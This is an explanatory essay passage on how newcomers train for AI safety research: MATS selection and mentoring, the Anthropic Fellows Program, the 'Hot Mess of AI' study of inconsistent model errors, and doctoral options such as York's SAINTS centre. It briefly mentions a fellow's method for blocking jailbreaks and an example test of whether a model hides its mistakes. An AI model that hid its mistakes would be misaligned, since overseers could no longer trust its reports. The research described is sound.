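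According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund supports individuals, including those without an employer, as well as organizations, typically with $10,000 to $150,000. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the fund's head, Lowe Lundin, is more worried about a shortage of organizations, and argues that the field has built plenty of fellowships and courses to train people but has done much less to start organizations that could employ them. Lundin says the fund aims to answer applicants quickly because those who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD.

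## MATS: a mentored program lasting months

Newcomers who wanted training but not a degree could also join a short program. AI Safety Camp, which accepted Richard Möhn for its Toronto camp, began in 2018. Participants work in small teams, each on one project, so they learn to divide up research and finish it with others. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, taught engineering at its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, first run in January 2022. Participants spent three weeks programming in pairs and building parts of language models from scratch. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in London, teaches similar skills in four or five weeks, with exercises on training, interpreting and evaluating models. People who finish either engineering course can run experiments faster, but they have had little practice at choosing a question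 or deciding what to do when the answer is ambiguous.

MATS tries to teach those decisions as well, by pairing each participant with an experienced researcher. ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021), in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, announced that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had started a trial of the program that autumn. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the early program, in which students researched alignment problems for two months under a mentor. It recommended just over $1 million for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. By then SERI had six mentors, including Hubinger and John Wentworth, and applicants answered written questions specific to the mentor they wanted.

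MATS is now an independent nonprofit, and the initials stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. It used to call its fellows scholars. In autumn 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. According to MATS, fellows in that autumn's cohort received $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as office space, housing and meals. Two months of the computing money is more than the $10,000 a year that the Buterin fellowship gives students for all research expenses.

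### Getting in

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Until then, each stream, a group of fellows working on one research agenda under one or more mentors, had reviewed its own applicants. MATS (2026) analyzed how the new process worked. The analysis, published as web pages, is unsigned, but MATS staff almost certainly produced it, because it draws on application records, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey, and was meant to help design the next round of selection.

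MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. A language model first screened out those who clearly fell short, fewer than one in ten. Language models then graded the others' materials against written rubrics, and 804 people went on to apply to particular streams. The streams ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants.

Most applicants chose the track for empirical research. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula that combined their grades:

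score = 0.50 × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

T = 0.50 × E + 0.30 × P + 0.20 × M

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. T combines machine learning engineering (E), general software engineering (P) and mathematics (M). MATS also multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If the grades run from 0 to 10, a pure mathematician with a 9 for research, rated distant, would end up with 5.4, less than someone with a 6 for research on AI safety.

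Staff chose the weights by judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with the weights that would best have predicted whether any stream ranked an applicant. The sample was 480 applicants who had reached the last stage, and streams ranked 65 of them. The best predictive weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering and 5% for soft skills. Machine learning engineering got no weight, although it makes up 17.5% of the official score. The machine learning grade may overlap too much with the other technical grades to add anything, or mentors may care about it less than MATS expected.

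The new weights would not have helped much. When an applicant ranked by a stream is paired at random with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher official score 67% of the time. The fitted weights raise this to 71%, and guessing would give 50%. The official score's figure rises to 82% among everyone who applied to the track, mostly because low scorers seldom reached the mentors who did the ranking. Streams working on oversight and control favored software engineering and soft skills, while interpretability streams favored mathematics and relevant research.

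*TASTE*, the study of researchers' judgments, showed how hard it is to agree on which proposals are promising. MATS nevertheless tested applicants' research taste. The test predicted how streams ranked applicants about as well as the official score did for the same people. Some applicants cheated and scored highly, but streams rarely ranked them.

*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes a successful application to the next cohort, in autumn 2026. The applicant had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science and had no machine learning experience on their résumé. They scored a mediocre 435 out of 600 on a coding test about evaluating the output of language models. The taste test presented a fictional AI-related scenario and asked for hypotheses and the order in which to investigate them. The applicant also wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams. Eight rejected them,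 and the ninth, OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview, mostly about a paper they had received the day before.

The whole application process took the applicant only 35 to 40 hours, but they had done much of the preparation earlier by writing three papers on mathematics and automated planning, one of them with a well-known mathematician. MATS asks referees to fill in a form instead of writing a letter.

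Some mentors prefer to judge applicants by watching them work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took 30 people into a remote training phase before the winter 2023–24 program. They attended lectures, watched him do research live, then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda admitted ten, mainly based on the sprint. In 2026, 14 of his trainees had scores too low to pass the central review, yet streams ranked 57% of them, mostly through his separate process. This doesn't prove the score was wrong, because Nanda was largely confirming his own earlier choices. He had, however, seen these people do research, whereas the language model scored them only from written accounts of it.

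### Matching fellows to projects

MATS's *Summer 2026* compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors. Some streams then offer a second round of matching. The largest group of mentors, which includes people from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, shares one application. At the start of the program, dozens of researchers pitch projects to the fellows, who spend about a week trying some out before submitting their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project usually becomes its primary mentor.

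Fellows get a better look at a mentor than most PhD applicants do. After a week on a project, a fellow can find out whether the data exist, the code runs and the mentor answers messages. A PhD applicant has to judge most of this from published papers and conversations with current students before committing several years.

Fellows' freedom to choose a topic depends on the stream. In one that builds cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In a more philosophical stream, the mentor describes his current research, asks what interests each fellow, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that about a quarter of scholars had total control over their research direction, another quarter had a project assigned or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between.

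An assigned project can be good training. Gleave and colleagues also want doctoral students to start with other people's ideas, but those students then have several years to try their own, while a MATS fellow may have only the extension. Someone who spends ten weeks carrying out a mentor's idea gets useful practice as a research contributor but rather little as a research lead.

### Meetings with the mentor

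Fellows in summer 2026 could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. In a winter 2023–24 MATS survey, scholars reported that their mentor spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. The median adds up to 20 hours over a ten-week program. A doctoral student who got Gleave and colleagues' minimum of an hour every other week would need about nine months to get as much.

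In these meetings the mentor takes over the supervisor's job of criticizing ideas and deciding, with the student, what to try next. The mentor can also judge whether the result would matter for safety, which a nominal advisor can't. One scholar from summer 2023 believed they would have worked on far less promising things without their mentor's taste. Another thought that more than 90% of the program's effect on them came from talking to their mentor, who noticed slight misconceptions.

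In summer 2023, around half of MATS scholars said their mentor discussed only the high-level direction of the project, while the rest got more help with implementation. One scholar in the next cohort appreciated the freedom their mentor gave them but would have liked more involvement. MATS later found that mentors who provided less value tended to be short of time or less experienced at mentoring. A doctoral student with an absent supervisor has the same problem but more time to find help elsewhere.

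Other fellows provide some of the help that doctoral students get from labmates. Most work in a shared office, where they can quickly tell each other what to read or why an approach is likely to fail. One fellow guessed that these conversations had tripled the speed of trying and revising ideas. When asked about each part of the program, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part or a significant part, compared with 72% for mentorship. Wentworth and Möhn had to organize such contact themselves, mostly online.

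### The research manager

MATS hired other staff because mentors had little time. In winter 2022–23 it set up a coaching team called Scholar Support, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. By the following summer the team had five coaches, who helped scholars plan projects, stop procrastinating and communicate better with their mentors. Ten scholars used half of the coaching hours.

The coaches kept these conversations confidential from the mentors. Mentors had a say in whether a scholar could stay for the extension, so scholars had a reason to hide problems from them. Doctoral students have a similar reason to hide problems from a supervisor who will write their references. But because the conversations were confidential, a mentor might not hear that a project had stalled.

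In autumn 2023 MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, who had mentored Tomasz Korbak from outside Korbak's university. A staff member met each of Perez's scholars every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a written summary. Perez said these summaries gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins. MATS adopted the arrangement more widely that winter and called it research management.

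A research manager does the part of a supervisor's job that requires regular attention more than expertise, such as noticing that a student has been stuck for two weeks, asking about a deadline or reminding them to apply for money. Independent researchers usually have nobody to do this. In winter 2023–24, the median scholar estimated that research management had saved 10 productive hours and valued it at $1,000. The median mentor estimated fewer hours saved (4) but a higher value ($3,000). These are guesses by people who had just received the help for free.

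A reader of the winter report asked whether managers should gradually stop writing these summaries and teach scholars to write their own, since keeping a mentor informed is an important skill. A MATS employee replied that scholars were extremely short of time during the ten-week phase and could learn such general skills elsewhere. Another staff member said they spent a fair amount of time helping people prepare for supervisor meetings, and used to let scholars edit the reports before Perez saw them. Doctoral students eventually have to learn how to keep a supervisor informed, usually after some meetings go badly.

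Not all the managers can judge the research itself. MATS's staff list includes people with doctorates in reinforcement learning, neuroscience and marine science, as well as a former insurance actuary, a former American diplomat and a former data analyst for a baseball team. Several offer technical guidance, and some took part in MATS themselves. But in summer 2023, helping scholars debug code, learn new tools or answer technical questions about machine learning wasn't explicitly anyone's job. Mentors provided this help only sometimes, and Rocket and colleagues listed it among the things to improve.

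MATS also has a community manager, whom fellows can ask for help with illness, stress or a conflict with their mentor. Such conflicts are easier to resolve than in a PhD program because a fellow who stays with an unsuitable mentor loses a few months instead of several years. Fellows have also occasionally switched streams.

### The research plan and the symposium

Halfway through the program, every fellow traditionally submits a research plan. In it, they name a way AI could cause harm, explain how their research might help prevent it, and set out a project with specific goals. In winter 2023–24, ten alumni graded the plans, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. Scholars in the previous cohort had lost more points on the sections about the harm and how to prevent it than on the project itself.

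The plan replaces part of the dissertation proposal and requires an argument about safety that a nominal advisor might never request. A university committee can stop a student from continuing, but the alumni mostly gave advice. Some scholars neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want an extension, and some mentors told them to work on their research instead. It was also rather late to change topic by the fifth week of a ten-week program.

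At the end, fellows present their work at a symposium. In winter 2023–24, each scholar had ten minutes to speak to other scholars and members of the local AI safety community, who graded the talks. The median grade was 86 out of 100. The summer 2023 rubric gave 50% of the points for explaining what the scholar had done, 30% for explaining why, and 20% for style.

Presenting at the symposium to people who know the field teaches fellows to explain a result quickly and prepares them for questions at conferences, but it is a weak substitute for a thesis examination. In a British viva, the examiners have read the whole thesis and can require months of corrections. The symposium audience hears a ten-minute talk about a project that may be only ten weeks old, and fellows don't fail. Strict examination would make little sense for unfinished work, but without it, the first outsiders who can reject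 the research are usually conference reviewers, if the fellow submits a paper.

### Turning the work into a paper

Ten weeks are often too short to finish a paper, so fellows can apply for an extension. For the summer 2026 cohort it lasted 6 to 12 months, up from about four months in earlier cohorts, and MATS had recently accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Extension fellows keep their mentors but meet them less often and make more of the decisions themselves. The extension is the part of MATS most like the later years of a PhD. Even with the longest extension, a fellow spends about 15 months in the program, less than a quarter of the median time for an American doctorate in computing.

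In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 scholars applied for an extension and MATS accepted 36. It considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan, and whether the scholar had won outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Outside funding served as a second opinion on the research, though a less independent one if the grantmaker also relied on the mentor's recommendation. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, and MATS now describes the extension as funded.

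During the extension, fellows are supposed to turn their project into a publication, usually their first. The mentor reads drafts and often becomes a coauthor, much as a doctoral supervisor would. According to MATS, 75% of the 36 scholars in the spring 2024 extension published something, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

A doctoral supervisor's longest commitment is to see a student through several projects, including some that fail, and nobody at MATS takes this on. A fellow whose first idea fails after eight months is at or near the end of the program. Fellows therefore have a reason to choose projects likely to produce something presentable within weeks, and mentors, who also want a paper, have little reason to discourage them.

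MATS also has no required courses in statistics or experimental design. A fellow may learn both from a strict mentor, workshops or an earlier degree, but nobody outside the project has to check. A university doesn't guarantee that doctoral students learn them either, but over five years a student has more teachers, committee members and reviewers who might notice a gap.

### Growth and the choice of mentors

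MATS grew slowly until 2024 and then much faster, and the number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows.

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | not stated | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

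The winter 2023–24 report also lists 23 mentors by name, which would lower the ratio to 2.7. The 2025 numbers of fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Summer 2025*, and the 2026 numbers were those planned for the cohort.

Most fellows share their mentor with more people than the average number of fellows per mentor suggests, because a fellow picked at random is more likely to come from a large group than a small one. Nanda alone had ten scholars in winter 2023–24. According to provisional figures, the median scholar in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others. Not all of the 100 mentors in 2026 gave a fellow an hour a week, since some projects had several mentors and some of the extra ones came to meetings only when needed.

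By winter 2024–25, finding willing mentors was no longer the main difficulty, though less than ten years earlier a doctoral student interested in alignment had struggled to find one willing professor. MATS received applications for that winter from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 scholars, but it had room for about 80.

This is partly because the field had grown, but MATS also requires much less of mentors than a university does of supervisors. A mentor doesn't need to be a professor, win a grant or commit to supervising anyone for five years. MATS finds and pays for the housing and offices, screens applicants and handles most of the administration, and the mentor gets a few months of help with research. Even so, 95% of mentors in winter 2023–24 said that time spent on one more scholar would have slowed their own projects.

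MATS chooses mentors with help from outside advisors. For winter 2024–25 it listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers. Nearly every prospective mentor got ratings from at least three of them. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted people with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and some between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It also used the advisors' recommendations to decide how many scholars each mentor would get.

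MATS calls the result a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisors, who help pick mentors, who pick scholars and often projects. This lets a small staff run a program covering many kinds of research they couldn't evaluate themselves. But a mistake early in the chain affects everything after it. If most advisors underrate an unusual approach, mentors who use it won't get in, and no applicant can choose it. MATS tried to correct for this by accepting some lower-rated mentors and giving more weight to specialists when considering neglected areas.

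MATS keeps the advisors' names private. One commenter objected that knowing how many advisors worked at AI companies or grantmakers was little help in deciding whether to trust them, and asked MATS to publish a list. MATS had explained that it couldn't reveal what a particular advisor said about a particular mentor. That is a good reason to keep the ratings confidential, but a weaker one for withholding all the names. By contrast, a student can find out which professors sit on a university department's admissions or hiring committee, or ask someone who knows.

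MATS's choice of mentors can affect the wider field. Fellows bring their own interests, but like doctoral students they can only choose among topics that somebody has agreed to supervise. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about 60 scholars and estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so it worried about steering the field by accident. Interpretability made up 44% of scholars' research in that cohort, and MATS planned to reduce this to 35% the following summer.

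### Fellows who already had doctorates

Many MATS scholars had already done some graduate study. In summer 2023, 13% of the 60 scholars had a PhD, 10% were studying for one, 40% had a master's degree or were working toward one, and 37% had at most a bachelor's degree. In winter 2023–24, the share with a PhD or in a PhD program rose to 28% of 63 scholars, including 10% who had finished. In that cohort, 30% had a master's degree or were working toward one, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and 3% had no college education.

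It is harder to tell what happened later, because the published figures describe applicants. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share at doctoral level rising from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, then falling to 8% in summer 2026. The fall is probably not real, because the percentages for 2026 add up to only 75%, which leaves out the degrees of about a quarter of applicants. The accompanying text says the doctoral share has shrunk modestly and the bachelor's share has grown, but in the table the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%.

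The two cohorts from 2023 complicate any comparison between MATS and a PhD. When a scholar with a doctorate in physics writes a good safety paper after ten weeks, some of the credit belongs to their doctoral training. They may have needed only a mentor who knew which questions mattered in AI safety, while a recent graduate has to learn which questions matter and how to do research at the same time.

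MATS can give current PhD students the mentor their department lacks. One scholar in summer 2023 would otherwise have been working on a thesis in pure mathematics, probably unrelated to alignment. A student like this can spend a few months with a safety researcher, perhaps find a coauthor, and then return to a supervisor who is still responsible for them. The autumn 2026 applicant, however, had to choose between MATS and a master's program in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon. MATS wanted an answer within days, so the applicant gave up their place in the master's program and canceled their housing in Pittsburgh.

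## The Anthropic Fellows Program and learning research inside a company

Some MATS mentors work at AI companies, but MATS runs the program and pays the fellows. In late 2024 Anthropic set up its own program, the Anthropic Fellows Program, which it announced as a way to help more people move into safety research. Over the previous year, Anthropic researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, much as Ethan Perez had with Tomasz Korbak.

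Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in mid-March 2025 and aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals. It wanted each fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Fellowships now last four months, with a possible extension. For the second cohort, Anthropic accepted 32 of 2,000 applicants, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). That is an acceptance rate of 1.6%, compared with 5.7% for MATS in summer 2026. By late 2026 more than 200 people had taken part in the program, so if the first cohort was as small as planned, over 150 of them joined after the second.

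Fellows are not employees, but Anthropic pays them well. In March 2026 it offered $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $16,700 a month, more than three times what MATS paid that autumn. It also provided about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, which is six times what a Buterin fellow gets in a year for all research expenses.

Applicants don't need a PhD, previous work in machine learning or published papers. They need to be fluent in Python, available full-time for four months, and allowed to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. The last requirement exists because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, manages the application process, which involves references, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research.

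Some fellows are already in doctoral training, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what share. Virginia Tech celebrated one of them, Bilgehan Sel, a doctoral student who works on safe decision-making in language models. Sel credits his advisor, Ming Jin, with shaping the technical and conceptual direction of his dissertation. The fellowship gives a student like Sel a second set of mentors, alongside a supervisor who already takes safety seriously.

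### Projects and results

Anthropic's mentors usually pitch the projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Baig and colleagues collected 93 of the proposals pitched to the cohorts of late 2025 and early 2026 for their study of research taste. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote the proposals, each about 700 words long and designed for one or two people with four months and the standard computing budget. Choosing among such proposals gives fellows practice in comparing good ideas, but somebody more senior has already rejected the bad ones and scaled the rest to fit the time available, which is much of what a research lead does.

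In March 2026 Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. Later that year it reported lower figures: over 65% of fellows had published work, and over 35% of those from past cohorts had joined the company. The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, since a fellow can write a paper without publishing it or turn down an offer. The newest fellows have also had little time to publish. Results may have worsened as the program grew, but the percentages aren't enough to tell.

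The hiring figure also partly measures recruitment. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, then watches them work for four months. Some of them could probably have gotten the job without the fellowship.

### From a mentor's hypothesis to a paper

A paper from the first cohort shows how quickly this can work. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, which is what many alignment researchers fear most. Or it might fail differently each time, in ways that serve no goal, so the results look more like industrial accidents.

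The hypothesis came from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who is now at Anthropic. In 2023 he published a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. In summer 2025 two fellows, Alexander Hägele and Aryo Pradipta Gema, set out with Sohl-Dickstein, Perez and Henry Sleight of Constellation to test the hypothesis by measuring AI models rather than collecting opinions.

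They used a standard way of splitting up errors:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes when the model attempts the same task again. If the right answer is C, a model that answers B every time has only bias, while one that keeps switching answers has a lot of variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the total error is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its incoherence is 25%. A larger model that cuts both to 0.05 is much more accurate, but its incoherence is 50%.

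The team gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, generally trying each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, the models' ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to head there reliably.

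The paper appeared in January 2026, and Hägele and colleagues published a blog post about it in February, less than a year after the first cohort's planned start. Many American doctoral students are still taking courses at that stage. But Hägele and Gema already had research experience. Hägele also listed an affiliation with EPFL in Switzerland, and Gema with the University of Edinburgh. In 2025 they had published a related journal paper on tasks where longer reasoning makes models perform worse, with Gema as first author. They also started with a hypothesis, a mentor who had thought about it for two years, and models that anyone could use. Hägele is the first author of the new paper and Sohl-Dickstein the last, the usual order for a student and a supervisor.

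Before publication, the team discussed the work with eight people whom it thanks by name. Harsher criticism came within days of the blog post. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the technical definition of incoherence was uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity shifted between that definition and the word's ordinary meaning. In the comments, one of the authors agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In another reply, the team conceded that it had written the blog post much more hastily than the paper, though far more people would read the post, and that parts of the post were sloppy. The team revised the post.

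The team stood by the paper's main conclusion. One reader found it absurd to suggest that capable systems become less coherent, since AI companies are competing to build agents that stay on task for longer. The team answered that companies work hard to reduce total error but put little effort into changing how it divides between bias and variance, so a future model could be very good at long tasks and still fail erratically when it does fail. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether measurements on 2025 models can predict the failures of far more capable ones. The team thought trends in such measurements were a better guide than thought experiments, and didn't expect to persuade the critic.

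*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion, focusing on the comparison between questions that take more and less reasoning. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take longer also tend to be harder. They had partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question, and found the same pattern.

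A supervisor or strict colleague might have caught the problem with the word "incoherence" in a draft. The fellows still got detailed criticism that few newcomers receive, probably because Anthropic's name drew many of the readers. The name also made readers more suspicious. One commenter thought the blog post read like an attempt to reassure people that AI won't try to take over the world, a motive nobody would probably suspect in a doctoral student's first paper.

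### Learning as an employee

The fellows whom Anthropic hires keep learning as employees, as many people without doctorates did before the program existed. Degree requirements vary by company and job title. In 2022, DeepMind required a PhD only for research scientists. In the March 2026 posting, Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience for all its full-time roles. Applicants therefore don't need a doctorate, but those without one still have to show in some other way that they can do research, such as through a fellowship. At companies that separate research engineers from research scientists, engineers may make many of the same decisions as scientists but still find it hard to move into a role where they choose the research question.

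New employees typically learn by taking on part of a project that someone else leads. An engineer might build a test of whether a model hides its mistakes, show the first results to the team, and learn that a simpler explanation fits them just as well. A colleague at the next desk can correct some errors in a few minutes, such as a misreading or a gap in someone's knowledge of earlier work. Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of safety researchers discussing proposals in pairs, and traced 17% of the disagreements to one person having misread the text and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work.

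Other disagreements take more experience to resolve. In the same recordings, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of how much a project's importance, novelty and chance of success should count. Newcomers need to see many projects succeed and fail before their own opinions on these questions are worth much. That exposure is probably the greatest advantage of learning research at a large company, because an employee can watch a dozen projects in the time it takes to finish one.

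However, a manager has less reason than a supervisor to care about a newcomer's later career, because a company judges managers mainly by what their teams produce. The easiest way to get good work from a talented engineer is to keep assigning the kind of work they already do well. The engineer then becomes an excellent research contributor but gets little practice at leading.

Some readers of the 2024 essay by Gleave and colleagues expected companies to train more alignment researchers than universities would. Others doubted that companies were well structured to train people from scratch.

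The fellows program offers some evidence for both sides. More than 200 people passed through it in under two years, while the Open Phil AI Fellowship supported 41 students in five classes. But 200 four-month fellowships add up to about 67 years of training, about as much as 12 American doctorates of median length. Anthropic also had to create a separate program, with outside help on admissions and office space, which suggests that its ordinary jobs were not an easy way in for newcomers. It also looks for fellows who can already carry out research or implement ideas quickly. The program is therefore better evidence that a company can turn capable engineers and doctoral students into safety researchers than that it can train beginners.

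### Models, topics and time

Employees of a leading AI company can study its unreleased models, with more computing power than any fellowship pays for. But fellows mainly use open models and the same paid interfaces as the public. An independent researcher with $60,000 for computing could run many of the same experiments, but would lack the program's mentors. Anthropic's list of potential mentors in 2026 included Perez, Sohl-Dickstein, Jan Leike and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and few university departments could offer a student so many senior people working on AI safety.

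Research inside a company can also reach users sooner. According to Anthropic, one fellow developed a method that uses only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The company made it a key component of the safeguards on some of its models. A doctoral student with the same idea would have had to publish it and hope a company noticed.

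In return, Anthropic has a large say in the topic, and fellows work on questions that fit its priorities. The company describes its approach for employees as "big science", in which everyone works as one team on a few large efforts instead of smaller, more specific puzzles. Someone with Wentworth's interests would have trouble fitting in, while a hands-off professor might let them pursue those interests for years.

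Fellows can publish more freely than many employees because the program aims to produce public papers and most of the experiments don't depend on company secrets. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment done on an open model. An employee who studies an unreleased model may have to leave out important details, wait for its release or not publish at all, which leaves them with less to show a future employer.

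Four months is also too short for questions that need years of thought. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wanted newcomers to have three years to think without a plan. Nobody can turn that into a 700-word proposal for a project that ends in a paper. An employee has longer, but has to justify the time to a manager whose priorities may change with the next model.

The program's scope has widened. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort expected to start in January 2027: safety, security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy. A fellow who learns to make models train faster will have a skill that both safety teams and teams trying to make AI more capable need.

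In 2026 newcomers could also work with safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, through MATS.

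## The growth of supervising faculty since 2019

A student who wants a doctorate rather than a company fellowship or a short program now has more professors to ask than Alex Turner had in 2018. It is hard to say how many more, because nobody seems to have kept a consistent count since 2019, and the available lists include both professors who work on alignment and professors who don't but would accept a student who does.

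### Lists of supervisors

The clearest sign of growth is the Future of Life Institute's list of faculty, the *AI Existential Safety Community*, which the institute recommends to people looking for a mentor for its Buterin fellowship. The list had 34 faculty members in April 2024, 63 in September 2026 and 64 in November.

Professors join by applying, and the institute invites those "interested in free funding for grad students or postdocs" who work on AI existential safety. The list therefore shows who would like outside funding for a student, and some of these professors may never have worked on alignment. It also includes people who are unlikely to supervise a machine learning dissertation, such as a visiting professor of law and a lecturer at an observatory. The 64th person listed is a senior researcher at Oxford whom the institute classed as non-faculty in 2024.

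80,000 Hours has a similar table for PhD applicants, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, which names 58 people but gives no date or rule for inclusion. It sorts them by research area, with 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, 7 under better use of human feedback, and 17 under other areas or several at once. Nineteen of the 58 are also on the institute's latest list, so the two lists together name 103 people.

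That number is too low in some ways, because neither list includes Prasad Tadepalli, who supervised Turner's work on power-seeking, or Aditi Raghunathan, a former Open Phil AI Fellow who studies robustness at Carnegie Mellon. It is also too high, because neither list reliably removes people who move or stop taking students. All 34 names from April 2024 were still on the institute's list in November 2026. Both lists place David Krueger at Cambridge, although he now teaches in Montreal.

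Far fewer than 103 of these people work mainly on alignment. Of the 19 on both lists, at least six work or have worked mainly on alignment as professors: Krueger, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Samuel Bowman at New York University. A slightly looser definition would include others, such as Yoshua Bengio, who is only on the 80,000 Hours table. Krueger and Hadfield-Menell were still students at the start of 2019, so even the strict count has grown, but only by a few people.

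The larger group still matters to students because most of its members can probably teach experimental method, and having several in one department makes it easier to change advisors. Since April 2024, three professors at Carnegie Mellon, Andrew Ilyas, Aran Nayebi and Niloofar Mireshghallah, have joined their colleague Vincent Conitzer on the institute's list. A student there who falls out with one of them, or whose advisor loses interest, can approach the others without leaving the university. Turner thought he might have to give up his degree in that situation.

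### The doctoral center at York

In Britain, public money has funded new places for students as well as professors' projects. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds much of the country's research, supports centers for doctoral training, which admit students in yearly cohorts and teach them some courses together. One of these centers, at the University of York, focuses on AI safety.

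In April 2023, panels chose 32 outline proposals for AI doctoral centers to go forward as full proposals. Their subjects ranged from drug discovery to music (UKRI, 2023), and only six of the 32 titles contained a word such as "safety", "trustworthy", "responsible" or "dependable". UKRI later awarded £117 million to 12 centers, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023), published the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. An equal split would give each center £9.75 million, or about £160,000 for each student York planned to train, though the actual shares probably differ.

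The York center, SAINTS (Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems), plans to take about 12 students a year for five years, 60 in all, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*. The yearly intake would be twice CHAI's record of six, set in 2020, and the total would exceed the 41 students the Open Phil AI Fellowship supported in five classes. The first students started in September 2024. If every cohort has been the planned size, about 36 students had started by autumn 2026, but the full-time degree takes four years, so the center will have few graduates before 2028.

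Applicants to York also don't need to find a willing supervisor, which was the obstacle that stopped many earlier students. The center asks them not to contact the academics who run it, because those academics help choose the students. Staff read anonymized applications, then invite the best applicants to York for an interview and group discussions. Students and supervisors agree on a project after the offer.

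Applicants don't need a research proposal either, and the formal requirements are modest for machine learning. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* asks for a first-class degree, or an upper second and a master's, in one of several subjects, including computer science, law, philosophy, economics and health sciences. Rogers-Smith's rough standard for a top American program was two papers. Students who can't program take a short course before York's first term. However, York limits the number of funded places for international students, and its living stipend of £20,780 a year is well below the $40,000 that American fellowships paid.

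Students spend much of their first six months on assessed courses and teamwork, then move toward their own projects. According to UKRI's summary of the proposal, each student will have a supervision team from several disciplines, including experts from industry. More than thirty partners, among them companies, regulators and charities, offer data, case studies and placements. Tomasz Korbak had to find his own external mentor while at Sussex. The center at York introduces students to external mentors, and a student who loses a company mentor can at least ask the center for another.

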